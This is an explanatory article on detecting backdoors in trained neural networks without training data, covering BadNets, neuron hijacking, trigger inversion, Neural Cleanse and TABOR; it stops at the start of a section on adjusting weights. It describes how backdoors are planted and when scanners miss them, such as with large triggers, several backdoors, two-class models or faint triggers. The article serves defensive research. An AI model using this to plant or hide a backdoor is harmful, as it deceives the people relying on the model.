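# Scanning neural networks for backdoors without the training data: ABS, TABOR and black-box methods

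## Backdoors and what a scanner has to work with

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a neural network. It appears only when an input has a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves as its users expect. Backdoor scanning means examining a finished network to decide whether it contains such behaviour, usually without access to its training data. Scanning is needed because training is expensive, so many organisations download networks from public repositories, buy them from a vendor or pay a cloud service to train them. They receive a file of numbers and cannot check how it was produced.

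A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its own output, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs for the training examples. Nobody writes down the rule the network learns, and nobody can read it from the weights the way a programmer reads source code, so a reviewer can't find a planted rule by looking for a suspicious line.

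### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They trained a network to find traffic signs in images from a car-mounted camera and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They then trained further copies that classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it has a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom. The sticker is the trigger. The speed-limit class is the target label, the class that the backdoor makes the network assign to inputs with the trigger. A clean sample is an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph without a sticker.

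Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored network for each of three stickers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. These networks correctly classified 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% of clean signs, averaged over the classes, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. When stop signs carried the sticker, the networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of them as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

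A buyer who tests such a network on clean photographs will therefore see roughly the accuracy the seller promised. But the average hides a drop on speed-limit signs. In the network with the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and it fell by a few points in the other two networks. Someone with a copy without the backdoor might have noticed the drop, but a buyer who receives a single network has nothing to compare it with.

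The figures for stickered stop signs are attack success rates, meaning how often the model assigns the target label to inputs that contain the trigger.

attack success rate = (stamped inputs assigned to the target label) / (all stamped inputs)

Researchers differ on whether the attack success rate should count images that already belong to the target class. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) include them in *DeBackdoor*, while others leave them out. Popovic and colleagues note that the choice makes little difference when the rate is near 100%. It matters more for weak triggers and for models with few classes. In a three-class sign reader with equally common classes, where speed-limit signs are the target, a sticker that does nothing would score about 33% if those signs were counted and close to zero if they were not.

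Backdoors also differ in which classes they affect. A universal backdoor works on inputs of every class, so the sticker would make the network read any sign as a speed limit. A label-specific backdoor works only on inputs of chosen classes, such as stop signs. An attacker can enforce that restriction during training by also putting the trigger on images of other classes and leaving their correct labels in place. The network then has to learn the combination of sticker and stop sign, not just the sticker. Test teams used this method in a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, as described in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Many scanners look only for universal backdoors.

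### How a backdoor gets in

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoor by poisoning the training data. They copied a share of the training images and pasted the sticker onto each copy, scaled to the size of the sign. They labelled the copies "speed limit", added them to the training set and trained the network in the usual way. This works because the network learns whatever features predict the label, and on the poisoned images the sticker predicts it perfectly.

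The same researchers had first tried the method on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The poisoned network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the unpoisoned network's, and the attack still succeeded when only a tenth of the training images were poisoned. Reese and colleagues cite later attacks that succeeded with 0.005% of the data poisoned.

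An attacker can also backdoor a network that somebody else has already trained, without the original training data. *ABS* (Liu, Lee et al., 2019) calls this neuron hijacking. The attacker finds neurons that react strongly to changes in the input and computes a trigger that drives them to exceptionally high activations. The attacker then partially retrains the network on inputs stamped with the trigger, which connects these high activations to the target label while keeping normal behaviour intact. The inputs for this retraining can be synthetic ones reconstructed from the network itself. Since the attack requires only the finished model, anyone who handles the file between its maker and its user could carry it out, even if the maker is honest and the training data is clean.

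An attacker with the file can also edit weights by hand. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer of a traffic-sign network that became active only when the sticker was present. They used this to strengthen an attack on people who download a network and retrain it for a new purpose. A backdoored US sign reader, retrained on Swedish signs, classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of stickered ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. So retraining a downloaded model does not reliably remove a backdoor. The finding also suggests that a backdoor can leave a trace in a few identifiable neurons, which is the idea behind ABS, a scanner that stimulates neurons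 one at a time.

### The stamping formula

Most scanners describe a trigger with one formula, which is simply the arithmetic of pasting a sticker onto an image. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, write it as

x_t = x ⊙ (1 − M) + Δ ⊙ M

Here x is the clean image and x_t is the image with the trigger. The mask M has one number per pixel and determines where the sticker goes. The pattern Δ holds the sticker's colours, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel keeps its original value where M is 0 and takes the pattern's value where M is 1. Values of M in between blend the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.2, the pattern has 0.9 there and M is 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375, which looks like a faint tint of the sticker over the sign.

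A scanner is not given the attacker's M and Δ, so a large family of methods searches for them by optimisation. This search, called trigger inversion, looks for a mask and a pattern that send many different images to one label. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask has 1,024 unknowns and the pattern has 3,072, since each pixel has three colour values. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs, the total is 200,704. There are too many combinations to try one by one, and scanners differ largely in how they steer the search.

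Some triggers do not fit the formula well. Liu and colleagues planted backdoors that respond to an Instagram filter, which changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so no fixed sticker can reproduce it. Other attackers bend the image slightly. In 2019, Guo and colleagues restricted TABOR to geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of the image, because they expected real attackers to prefer simple triggers. Anyone who relies on such a scanner also relies on that guess about attackers.

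### Three different jobs

"Backdoor detection" refers to three tasks that have little in common in practice. The first is to spot and hold back triggered inputs, such as a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it, while the model is in use. STRIP, a well-known method of this kind, heavily perturbs each incoming image and checks whether the predicted class changes. Predictions for ordinary images change, whereas triggered images tend to keep the target label because the trigger overpowers the perturbation. The second task is to judge the whole model before anyone relies on it, without having a triggered input. The third is to remove a backdoor, for instance by cutting out neurons that stay inactive on clean images, or by retraining the model on stickered stop signs labeled "stop".

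*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) proposes an algorithm that detects poisoned inputs as they arrive, although its title suggests a method for judging models. Such a filter can protect a deployed system, but a buyer cannot use it to judge a model on delivery. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) divide defences into those applied before or during training, those applied after training, and those applied "in-flight", while the classifier is in use. TABOR, ABS and the other scanners compared below belong to the second group because they aim to judge a finished model.

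Removing backdoors and discarding suspicious models both depend on a diagnosis that is right most of the time. Reese and colleagues give two reasons not to skip the scan and run a removal procedure on every model. Removal always reduces accuracy somewhat on clean inputs, so it damages a model without a backdoor for no benefit. If the model does have a backdoor, removal may not eliminate it and may only make it fire less often. Xiang and colleagues recommend discarding every suspicious model, but that is hard to do when a model was expensive to train.

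Trigger inversion can also help remove a backdoor, because it produces a candidate trigger as well as a verdict. The user can stamp the candidate on clean images, give them their correct labels and retrain the model. This works only to the extent that the candidate resembles the real trigger. That is one reason some researchers grade a scanner on whether it flags the model, whether it identifies the right target label, and how closely its reconstructed trigger matches the attacker's.

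### Taking stock: access and data

The choice of scanner depends on what the defender has. A defender with the full training set can use a different family of methods, which run the training images through the network and look for a class whose examples form two separate clusters in a late layer, one of genuine members and one of poisoned additions. Few people who receive a finished model have its training set, and even a clean training set doesn't rule out a backdoor added after training.

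Scanners also differ in how much access they have to the model. In the most limited case, the scanner sends in a photograph and gets back only a label, such as "speed limit". Some models also return class scores, such as 0.95 for speed limit and 0.04 for stop. Both cases count as black-box access, since the scanner can only send inputs and read outputs. With gradient access, it can also compute how the output changes with each input value. White-box access is the fullest kind and lets the scanner read the weights and the activations of inner neurons. Computing gradients normally requires the weights, so a person who holds an ordinary model file usually has both gradient and white-box access.

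Each reduction in access makes the search for a trigger harder. Suppose a scanner has to find which changes to a stop sign would raise the speed-limit score. With gradients, one backward pass through the network shows how a small change to each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image would affect that score. With scores only, the straightforward method is to change each value slightly in turn and query the model again, which takes about 3,072 extra queries per image for a single step of the search. Query-based scanners can instead estimate the gradient from random changes, which takes fewer queries, or search by trial and error, but the missing gradient still puts them at a disadvantage. With labels only, even changing values one at a time fails for most images, because a tiny change almost never alters the label, and an unchanged label gives no guidance for the search.

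A scanner may also need clean samples. A user may well have some without having any of the training data. For example, Xiang and colleagues note that if the maker trained a dog breed classifier on one collection of photographs, the user can test it with another, independent collection. They add that the samples don't need labels if the classifier is accurate enough to supply them. Some users have very few samples. Liu and colleagues point to published models that come with a single test image per class.

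Methods differ widely in how many samples they need. For a classifier that distinguishes 43 kinds of traffic sign, one image per class means 43 images, and 40 per class means 1,720. Too few samples can ruin a scan. Liu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, the 2019 scanner on which many later ones build, on models with triggers covering 6% of the image. It detected about 67% of these models with all 50,000 training images, and 20% with one image per class, or ten images in total. These are a competitor's measurements, but a drop is expected because many more patterns can fool a model by accident on ten images than on 50,000.

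Some methods also need a collection of other models known to be clean or backdoored. These are called shadow models when the defender trains them to learn how the two kinds differ. Xiang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect such labelled examples in practice. That seems right for a small firm checking one downloaded model, but less so for a laboratory that checks hundreds of models of the same design.

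The table compares nine scanners by the minimum access and the clean samples each one needs. Besides those already named, it includes DeepInspect, which trains a second network to generate triggers; DF-TND (Data-Free TrojanNet Detector); B3D, introduced in *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021); AEVA (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021); and BProm, which compares a suspect model with shadow models by adapting each to an unrelated task.

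| Scanner | Least access needed | Clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | Weights and inner activations | At least one per class |
| DF-TND | Weights and inner activations | None; can start from random noise |
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients | A set; detection suffers when it is small |
| TABOR | Gradients | A set of labelled test samples |
| DeepInspect | Gradients | None; reconstructs substitute inputs from the model |
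| B3D | Class scores | A set |
| DeBackdoor | Class scores | A small set |
| BProm | Class scores | A small set, plus a second dataset and shadow models |
| AEVA | Labels only | 40 per class |

The access column lists the minimum access to the model that each scanner needs. Someone who holds the weights can also run AEVA, using only the labels the model returns. Someone who can only query an online service and sees only labels has no other option in the table. No scanner listed works with only labels and no clean samples. The two that need no samples use the model's internals instead.

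### What "black-box" means, and to whom

ABS and TABOR can scan a model without its training data, but both need some clean samples and access to the model's internals, so neither is fully data-free or strictly black-box. Descriptions of these tools often don't separate these three requirements.

Liu and colleagues state that ABS needs the model and at least one sample for each label. The scanner runs a sample through the network, picks a neuron, changes its activation and observes what happens to the output. This is impossible through an online service that returns only answers. One image per class is a very small requirement, and most of the published ABS results used that number.

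TABOR is more confusing, and the confusion starts in its own first paper. In the 2019 preprint, Guo and colleagues assume that the user "can only observe the probabilistic output of the model" and knows nothing of the internal weights, so that the method will work on a black-box model. They also set aside an earlier technique partly because it needs those weights. Later in the same preprint they solve their search problem by gradient descent, with a standard algorithm named Adam. The two statements do not fit together. Let L be the loss that the search tries to reduce, a measure of how far the model is from giving the target label. To improve the pattern and the mask, gradient descent needs

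∂L/∂Δ = M ⊙ ∂L/∂x_t and ∂L/∂M = (Δ − x) ⊙ ∂L/∂x_t

Both expressions contain ∂L/∂x_t, which measures how the loss changes with each value of the stamped image. Computing it exactly requires working backwards through the network's layers using their weights. A user who sees only probabilities could estimate it by querying the network repeatedly, but the preprint's description of the optimisation mentions Adam but not such an estimate.

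The 2020 conference version, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wang and colleagues), drops the probabilities-only assumption but still uses the Adam optimizer. It assumes the user has clean training and testing samples and lacks only the contaminated training images, which is more data than "no training data" suggests. Anyone running TABOR will probably need the model's weights and a reasonable supply of labelled images.

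DeepInspect raises the same problem. The DeepInspect paper presents it as a black-box method, but in the AEVA paper, Guo and colleagues (a different group from TABOR's, despite the shared surname) object that it is not black-box because it uses the model's parameters to train its trigger generator. Accounts also differ on whether DeepInspect uses clean samples. TABOR's conference version groups it with methods that have clean test data, although DeepInspect is designed to work without such data by reconstructing substitute inputs from the model.

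Even among methods that work through queries, "black-box" has a looser and a stricter sense. Popovic and colleagues call a model a black box if the user can run it on any input but cannot alter it or compute its gradients, and their scanner reads the model's class probabilities. The AEVA paper uses the strictest sense, in which the model reveals only its final label, and counts B3D's need for confidence scores as a weakness. A user should therefore check whether a "black-box" scanner needs labels, scores, or gradients, which queries cannot supply.

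### Measuring how often a scanner is right

To evaluate a scanner, researchers run it on a collection of models whose status they know. Two rates describe the outcome.

true positive rate = (backdoored models flagged) / (all backdoored models)

false positive rate = (clean models flagged) / (all clean models)

The true positive rate, which papers often call the detection rate, and the false positive rate mean little without each other. A scanner that flags every model, for example, has a true positive rate of 100%. How likely a flagged model is to be backdoored depends on both rates and on how common backdoored models are.

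Most scanners first compute a score, such as the attack success rate of the best trigger they could find, and flag the model if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold can catch more backdoored models, but it can also flag more clean ones. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80, and three clean ones score 0.85, 0.45 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.95 catches two of the three backdoored models and flags no clean ones. A threshold of 0.75 catches all three but also flags one clean model.

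The AUC, or area under the curve (also AUROC or ROC-AUC), summarizes a scanner's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

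Someone still has to find that threshold, and a perfect AUC can hide how hard that is. Popovic and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 for DeBackdoor against LIRA, an attack whose trigger is faint noise. In one version of the test, on traffic signs, the backdoored models averaged a score of 59.3% and the clean ones 10.2%. Against another attack, they flag a model when its score exceeds 95%. Given their average, no more than about 62% of the backdoored LIRA models could have scored that high, so a user applying the same rule would have passed at least a third of them as clean.

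The definition of a detection can affect the reported detection rate just as much. In TABOR's conference paper, Guo and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored traffic-sign models, and it raised an alarm on six. It flagged the true target label in five of the six, but in four of those it also flagged other labels. The true positive rate is 30% if any alarm counts, 25% if the alarm must include the true label, and 5% if it must flag only that label.

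The number of test models also limits how well a scanner's false positive rate can be estimated. For each of their five datasets, Guo and colleagues tested TABOR on 20 backdoored models and only one clean one. The false positive rate for each dataset could therefore only be 0% or 100%, and their finding that TABOR raised no false alarms rests on five clean models. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 144 clean models and 177 backdoored ones, which allows a much more reliable estimate, at least for models like the ones they built.

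## Searching for a trigger class by class with Neural Cleanse

In a traffic-sign classifier with a universal backdoor, a small sticker can make the model read a stop sign as a speed limit. Making it read the same sign as a yield sign would require changing much of the image. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean samples to that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) counts both TABOR and ABS among the scanners built on this search.

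The attacker's trigger is a patch that makes the model output the target label, so the smallest patch for that label can't be larger than the trigger. Attackers also have a motive to keep triggers small, because people notice large ones. The other classes have no planted shortcut, so Wang and colleagues expected the smallest patches for those classes to be much larger.

### The objective

The search uses the stamping formula, with a mask M and a pattern Δ as the unknowns. For a candidate label y, it minimises

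(average over clean images of ℓ(y, f(x_t))) + λ · ‖M‖₁

Here f(x_t) is the model's output for the stamped image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The L1 size of the mask, ‖M‖₁, is the sum of its entries. A 4-by-4 square that fully covers the pixels beneath it has size 16, and so does a faint tint of strength 0.25 spread over 64 pixels. The number λ sets the weight of the mask's size relative to the loss.

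Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on the training images, which a buyer would not have. They then repeated the scans with half of the test images and reached the same verdict on each model as before.

No single λ suits all classes. If λ is too low, the patch stays larger than necessary, and if it is too high, the patch shrinks until it stops working. The search program in Wang (2018), *visualizer.py*, therefore adjusts λ as it runs. λ starts at zero, so the patch's size has no effect on the search at first. Once the patch has sent at least 99% of the images to the label for ten steps in a row, the program gives λ a positive value. After that, by default, it multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten successive steps at or above 99% and divides it by about 1.84 after ten successive steps below 99%. The program keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%, and stops early once λ has both risen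 and fallen and the best mask has barely shrunk for 20 steps.

If every patch succeeds about 99% of the time, Neural Cleanse can't use the success rate to tell which class has a backdoor and has to compare the sizes of the masks instead.

### The outlier test

After the search, the scanner has one mask size per class and has to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. It computes the median size and each size's distance from that median. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each class then gets a score:

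score = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For values that follow a normal distribution, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so a score of 2 means two standard deviations from the median. Wang and colleagues flag every class whose mask is smaller than the median and scores above 2. They call the score of the smallest mask the model's anomaly index.

Take a model with ten classes and these mask sizes:

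25, 92, 96, 98, 100, 104, 106, 110, 115, 120

The median is 102, halfway between 100 and 104. The distances from it are 77, 10, 6, 4, 2, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 18, and their median is 7. The first class scores 77 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 7.4, so the scanner flags it. Using the mean and standard deviation would have given a score of only about 2.7, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

Suppose the attacker used a large trigger and the first size is 90. The median is still 102 and the MAD is still 7, but the score drops to 12 / 10.4, or about 1.2. The scanner passes the model, even though the backdoored class still has the smallest mask. The first mask would have to be smaller than about 81 for the scanner to flag it.

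Wang and colleagues say that a value with a score above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, which is not the probability that the model has a backdoor. The figure also assumes that sizes are normally distributed, and it applies to one value at a time. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the median, or about one class in a clean model with 43 classes. The threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb that needs checking on real models.

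### Results on the original six models

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four by poisoning the training data, as in BadNets, using a white square that covered roughly 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the inventors of an early neuron-hijacking attack and had triggers covering 7% of the image. The table gives the L1 norm of the mask for each planted trigger and for the one the search recovered.

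| Model | Classes | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger | Clean labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

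All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The scanner flagged the true target label every time. The sample is small, however, and because the two Trojan models share one clean original, the absence of false alarms is based on five clean models. In the YouTube Face model, the scanner also flagged 23 clean labels. The model is still correctly identified as backdoored, but the user has 24 candidates for the target label.

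In the four poisoned models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one and was somewhat smaller, because the search drops pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. In the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. Such a patch is good enough for detecting the backdoor but much less useful for repairing the model. Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in one layer of Trojan Square that reacted most to the recovered patch. The patch's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

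"Neural Cleanse" also tests how large a trigger can get before detection fails. On traffic signs, the anomaly index fell below the detection threshold of 2 once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit depends on the size of the clean classes' masks, which tend to be larger in models with many classes. The method detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image in the ten-class digit model and up to 39% in YouTube Face.

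The test can also fail when one model has several backdoors, because it relies on most classes being normal. If five of the ten classes in the example had masks of size 25, the median would fall to 64.5, the MAD would rise to 39.5, and the anomaly index would be 0.67. With traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 labels had their own trigger. The search still recovered the right patch for each of these labels, so a person looking at the patches might have noticed the backdoors that the outlier test missed.

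### Why the search always finds a pattern

Neural Cleanse also finds a patch for a class without a backdoor. If the mask is 1 everywhere and the pattern is a genuine photograph of the class, every stamped image becomes that photograph, and any accurate model assigns it the class's label. In a 32-by-32 image, this solution has size 1,024. The search can usually find a smaller one, since a few features of the class are often enough to produce the label.

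Getting a pattern back from Neural Cleanse is no evidence of a backdoor. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe a case from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse found a patch that sent images to "airplane" with near-perfect success, though nobody had planted it, and the patch looked like an airplane. They link such patches, also known as natural triggers, to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool an ordinary model on many images. Wang's program also returns the last mask it tried if no patch reaches 99% success.

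The size of the pattern is evidence only if the search gets close to the smallest one, and it often doesn't. It can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the mask and pattern helps but a very different pair would be better. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication of mask and pattern in the stamping formula. The gradient for the pattern contains the factor M, so where the mask is near zero, the pattern hardly changes and the search is unlikely to find a colour that would make the pixel useful. The gradient for the mask contains the factor Δ − x, so where the pattern resembles the picture, the classification loss barely changes the mask, and the λ term keeps pushing it towards zero.

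To measure the effect, Tao and colleagues dropped the mask and optimised the pixel changes directly. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse altered 725 pixels, most only faintly tinted, to turn planes into dogs, and succeeded on 66% of test images. Their method altered 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%. In a clean model for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Neural Cleanse altered 26,583 pixels, over half the picture, to turn turtles into kangaroos, and fooled the model on 28% of unseen images. Their method altered 822 pixels and fooled it on 70%. The sizes used in the outlier test can therefore be far above the true minimum.

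This can cause errors in both directions. If the search gets stuck on the target label, its mask comes out too large and the scanner misses the backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum note that this can happen even with the simple stickers Neural Cleanse was designed to find. If a clean class gets an unusually small mask, the scanner raises a false alarm. A better search can help without changing the outlier test. Tao and colleagues scanned four published models with a backdoor called WaNet, which is triggered by a slight warping of the image. Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed all four, while their new search gave 2.25 to 3.15 and detected them all.

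Neural Cleanse has done much worse in independent tests than the first six models suggested. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested it on four network designs, with 19 to 152 layers, using CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. For each of the eight combinations, they trained a clean model and a backdoored one with a plain trigger that covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one combination. In two it flagged the clean model as well, and in the other five it missed the backdoor. As the networks got deeper, the recovered patches looked more like the target class and less like the trigger.

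Lukas and Kerschbaum, by contrast, found backdoors easier to detect in large models and datasets, although the recovered patch often differed from the real trigger. The number of classes may explain part of the disagreement. Their larger dataset was ImageNet, while Qiu and colleagues used models with 10 or 43 classes.

Faint triggers that cover the whole image are even harder to find. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) adapted Neural Cleanse to versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and planted backdoors while tuning the text side of the model. Neural Cleanse's AUC was 0.495, no better than chance. Some of these triggers changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, whereas Neural Cleanse's search rewards small masks and so tends to concentrate the change in a few pixels.

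### Cost with many classes

Neural Cleanse runs a separate optimisation for every class, so scanning time grows in proportion to the number of classes. On YouTube Face, one class took 14.6 seconds on average and all 1,283 took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. For the larger Trojan models, a full scan could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues shortened the scan by first stopping the search for every class early, because the ranking of classes by mask size settles after about ten rounds and later rounds mostly refine the patches. They then ran the full search only on the 100 classes with the smallest masks and on 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread. This took 1.3 hours for YouTube Face and gave almost the same anomaly index, 3.92 instead of 3.91. The shortcut could fail if the target label's mask shrinks too slowly at first to be among the 100 smallest.

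Label-specific backdoors take even more computation to find. A sticker that works only on stop signs may not show up in a search over all signs, so the scanner has to search each pair of source and target classes separately. With 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues successfully tried this on one digit model with a backdoor for a single pair. In the IARPA programme, trigger inversion methods performed acceptably in more than half of the test rounds, but Reese and colleagues list heavy computation and the need for careful tuning among the methods' main limitations.

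### Too few classes for an outlier

The scan takes little compute when there are few classes, but the outlier test becomes unreliable. Qiu and colleagues proved that the test can never flag a model with two classes. Call the two mask sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is halfway between them, so both sizes are (b − a)/2 away from it, and the MAD is also (b − a)/2. The anomaly index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. A medical classifier that outputs only "disease" or "no disease" would pass even if one mask had size 5 and the other 500.

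Three classes are enough to raise an alarm, but the result depends heavily on chance, because normal variation has to be estimated from only two other classes, whose mask sizes may be close together or far apart by accident. Mask sizes of 97, 100 and 101 give an index of 2.02, so the scanner flags a model whose masks are nearly the same size. Sizes of 25, 100 and 130 give an index of 1.69, so the scanner passes a model with one mask much smaller than the others.

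Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, avoid the comparison between classes altogether. For each image of a class, they find the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, and then measure how often the same change works on other images of that class. They call the average the expected transferability, or ET. For two random images of the class, let P_both be the probability that each one's change works on the other, and P_neither the probability that neither does. Then

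ET = ½ + ½ (P_both − P_neither)

In a clean model, the smallest change that causes one image to be misclassified usually fails on another, so P_neither is larger than P_both and ET stays at or below ½. A backdoor lets the same small change move many images to the target label, which raises P_both and pushes ET above ½. Xiang and colleagues can therefore use ½ as a fixed threshold for each class, even when the model has only two classes or both are targets.

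## TABOR: adding constraints to the trigger search

Neural Cleanse evaluates the patch it finds for each class only by size. This fails when the attacker's trigger is large, or when the search stops at a patch much larger than the smallest one. TABOR (TrojAn Backdoor inspection based on non-convex Optimization and Regularization) runs the same class-by-class search but adds regularization, meaning penalties that make the search favour some solutions over others. The penalties reflect the expected shape and position of a planted trigger, and how the model is expected to behave once the trigger is removed.

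TABOR has two versions, and a user should check which one a program implements. The 2019 preprint adds four penalties to the search and ranks the results with a five-part score. The 2020 paper, presented at the data-mining conference ICDM, keeps one of the penalties, trims each trigger in a separate step and uses a two-part score.

### False triggers in two traffic-sign models

For the preprint, Guo and colleagues trained one clean traffic-sign classifier and one with a backdoor, then searched both for triggers. Some of the false triggers they found were far too large and usually didn't overlap the planted trigger. Others were made up of scattered pixels. A few were compact and looked like a real sticker, but they were in the middle of the picture and covered the sign. The search also found the planted trigger, but surrounded by unnecessary pixels.

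Such an overlay is a poor copy of the trigger but still leads to the right verdict. The other patches can cause a false alarm or make the true target label harder to identify. When the researchers stamped these patches on clean images, some of the images fooled the model, so the patches were natural triggers. The preprint deliberately excludes natural triggers from its scope and tries to flag only planted ones.

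Two models are weak evidence for general rules. The search formula in the preprint also lacks Neural Cleanse's penalty on mask size. If the researchers ran the formula as printed, some very large patches were to be expected.

### Four penalties

TABOR's search minimises the classification loss plus four penalties:

(sum over clean images of ℓ(y, f(x_t))) + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄

As in the Neural Cleanse search, y is the candidate label, f(x_t) is the model's output for the stamped image, M is the mask and Δ is the pattern.

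R₁ penalises size:

R₁ = λ₁ · E(M) + λ₂ · E(Δ′), where Δ′ = (1 − M) ⊙ Δ

E is the elastic net, the sum of the L1 norm and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Δ′ is the part of the pattern outside the mask. Its colours have no effect on the stamped image where M is 0, so the second term mainly removes unused colours from the pattern.

Guo and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected it to give sparser masks than the L1 norm on large images, but the arithmetic doesn't clearly support this. A solid 8-by-8 square has an L1 norm of 64 and an L2 norm of 8, for a total of 72. A faint tint of strength 0.25 over 256 pixels has the same L1 norm but an L2 norm of 4, for a total of 68. Adding the L2 norm therefore gives the tint a slightly lower penalty than the square, even though the tint covers more pixels.

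R₂ penalises scatter:

R₂ = λ₃ · s(M) + λ₄ · s(Δ′)

s(M) = Σ (M_{i,j} − M_{i,j+1})² + Σ (M_{i,j} − M_{i+1,j})²

The function s compares each pixel of the mask with its neighbours to the right and below and adds up the squared differences, so only edges contribute. For a solid 8-by-8 square in the middle of the image, s is 32, the number of edge steps. Scattering the same 64 pixels so that none touch raises s to 256. If the square is in a corner, two of its sides lie against the image border and s drops to 16. The smoothness measure therefore favours corners, although the preprint introduces it only as a remedy for scatter.

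R₃ deals with patches that cover the main object:

R₃ = λ₅ · ℓ(y_x, f(x ⊙ (1 − M)))

Here y_x is the true class of image x, and the expression x ⊙ (1 − M) is that image with the pixels in the trigger area set to zero. If the trigger area is in a corner, a stop sign is still recognisable and the penalty is small. The penalty rises if the trigger area covers the word "stop", because the model will then probably get the sign wrong.

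R₄ is meant to trim the margin around an overlay:

R₄ = λ₆ · ℓ(y, f(M ⊙ Δ))

The model should still output the target label when its input is the trigger alone on an empty background. The idea comes from explainable AI, which includes methods for finding the smallest set of pixels sufficient to produce a model's output. In a stamped image, that set should be the trigger. Guo and colleagues first write the penalty with a separate explanation mask, then set that mask equal to M and simplify. The simplification is exact only if every entry of M is 0 or 1, but entries can take any value in between during the search. At a pixel where M is 0.5, for example, the simplified formula omits the quarter of the photograph's brightness that should remain.

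R₄ is also weak against natural triggers. The airplane-like patch that Lukas and Kerschbaum found would probably still be classified as an airplane on an empty background, so R₄ would hardly penalise it. If the patch is small and sits in a corner, the other three penalties would hardly affect it either.

### Adjusting six weights

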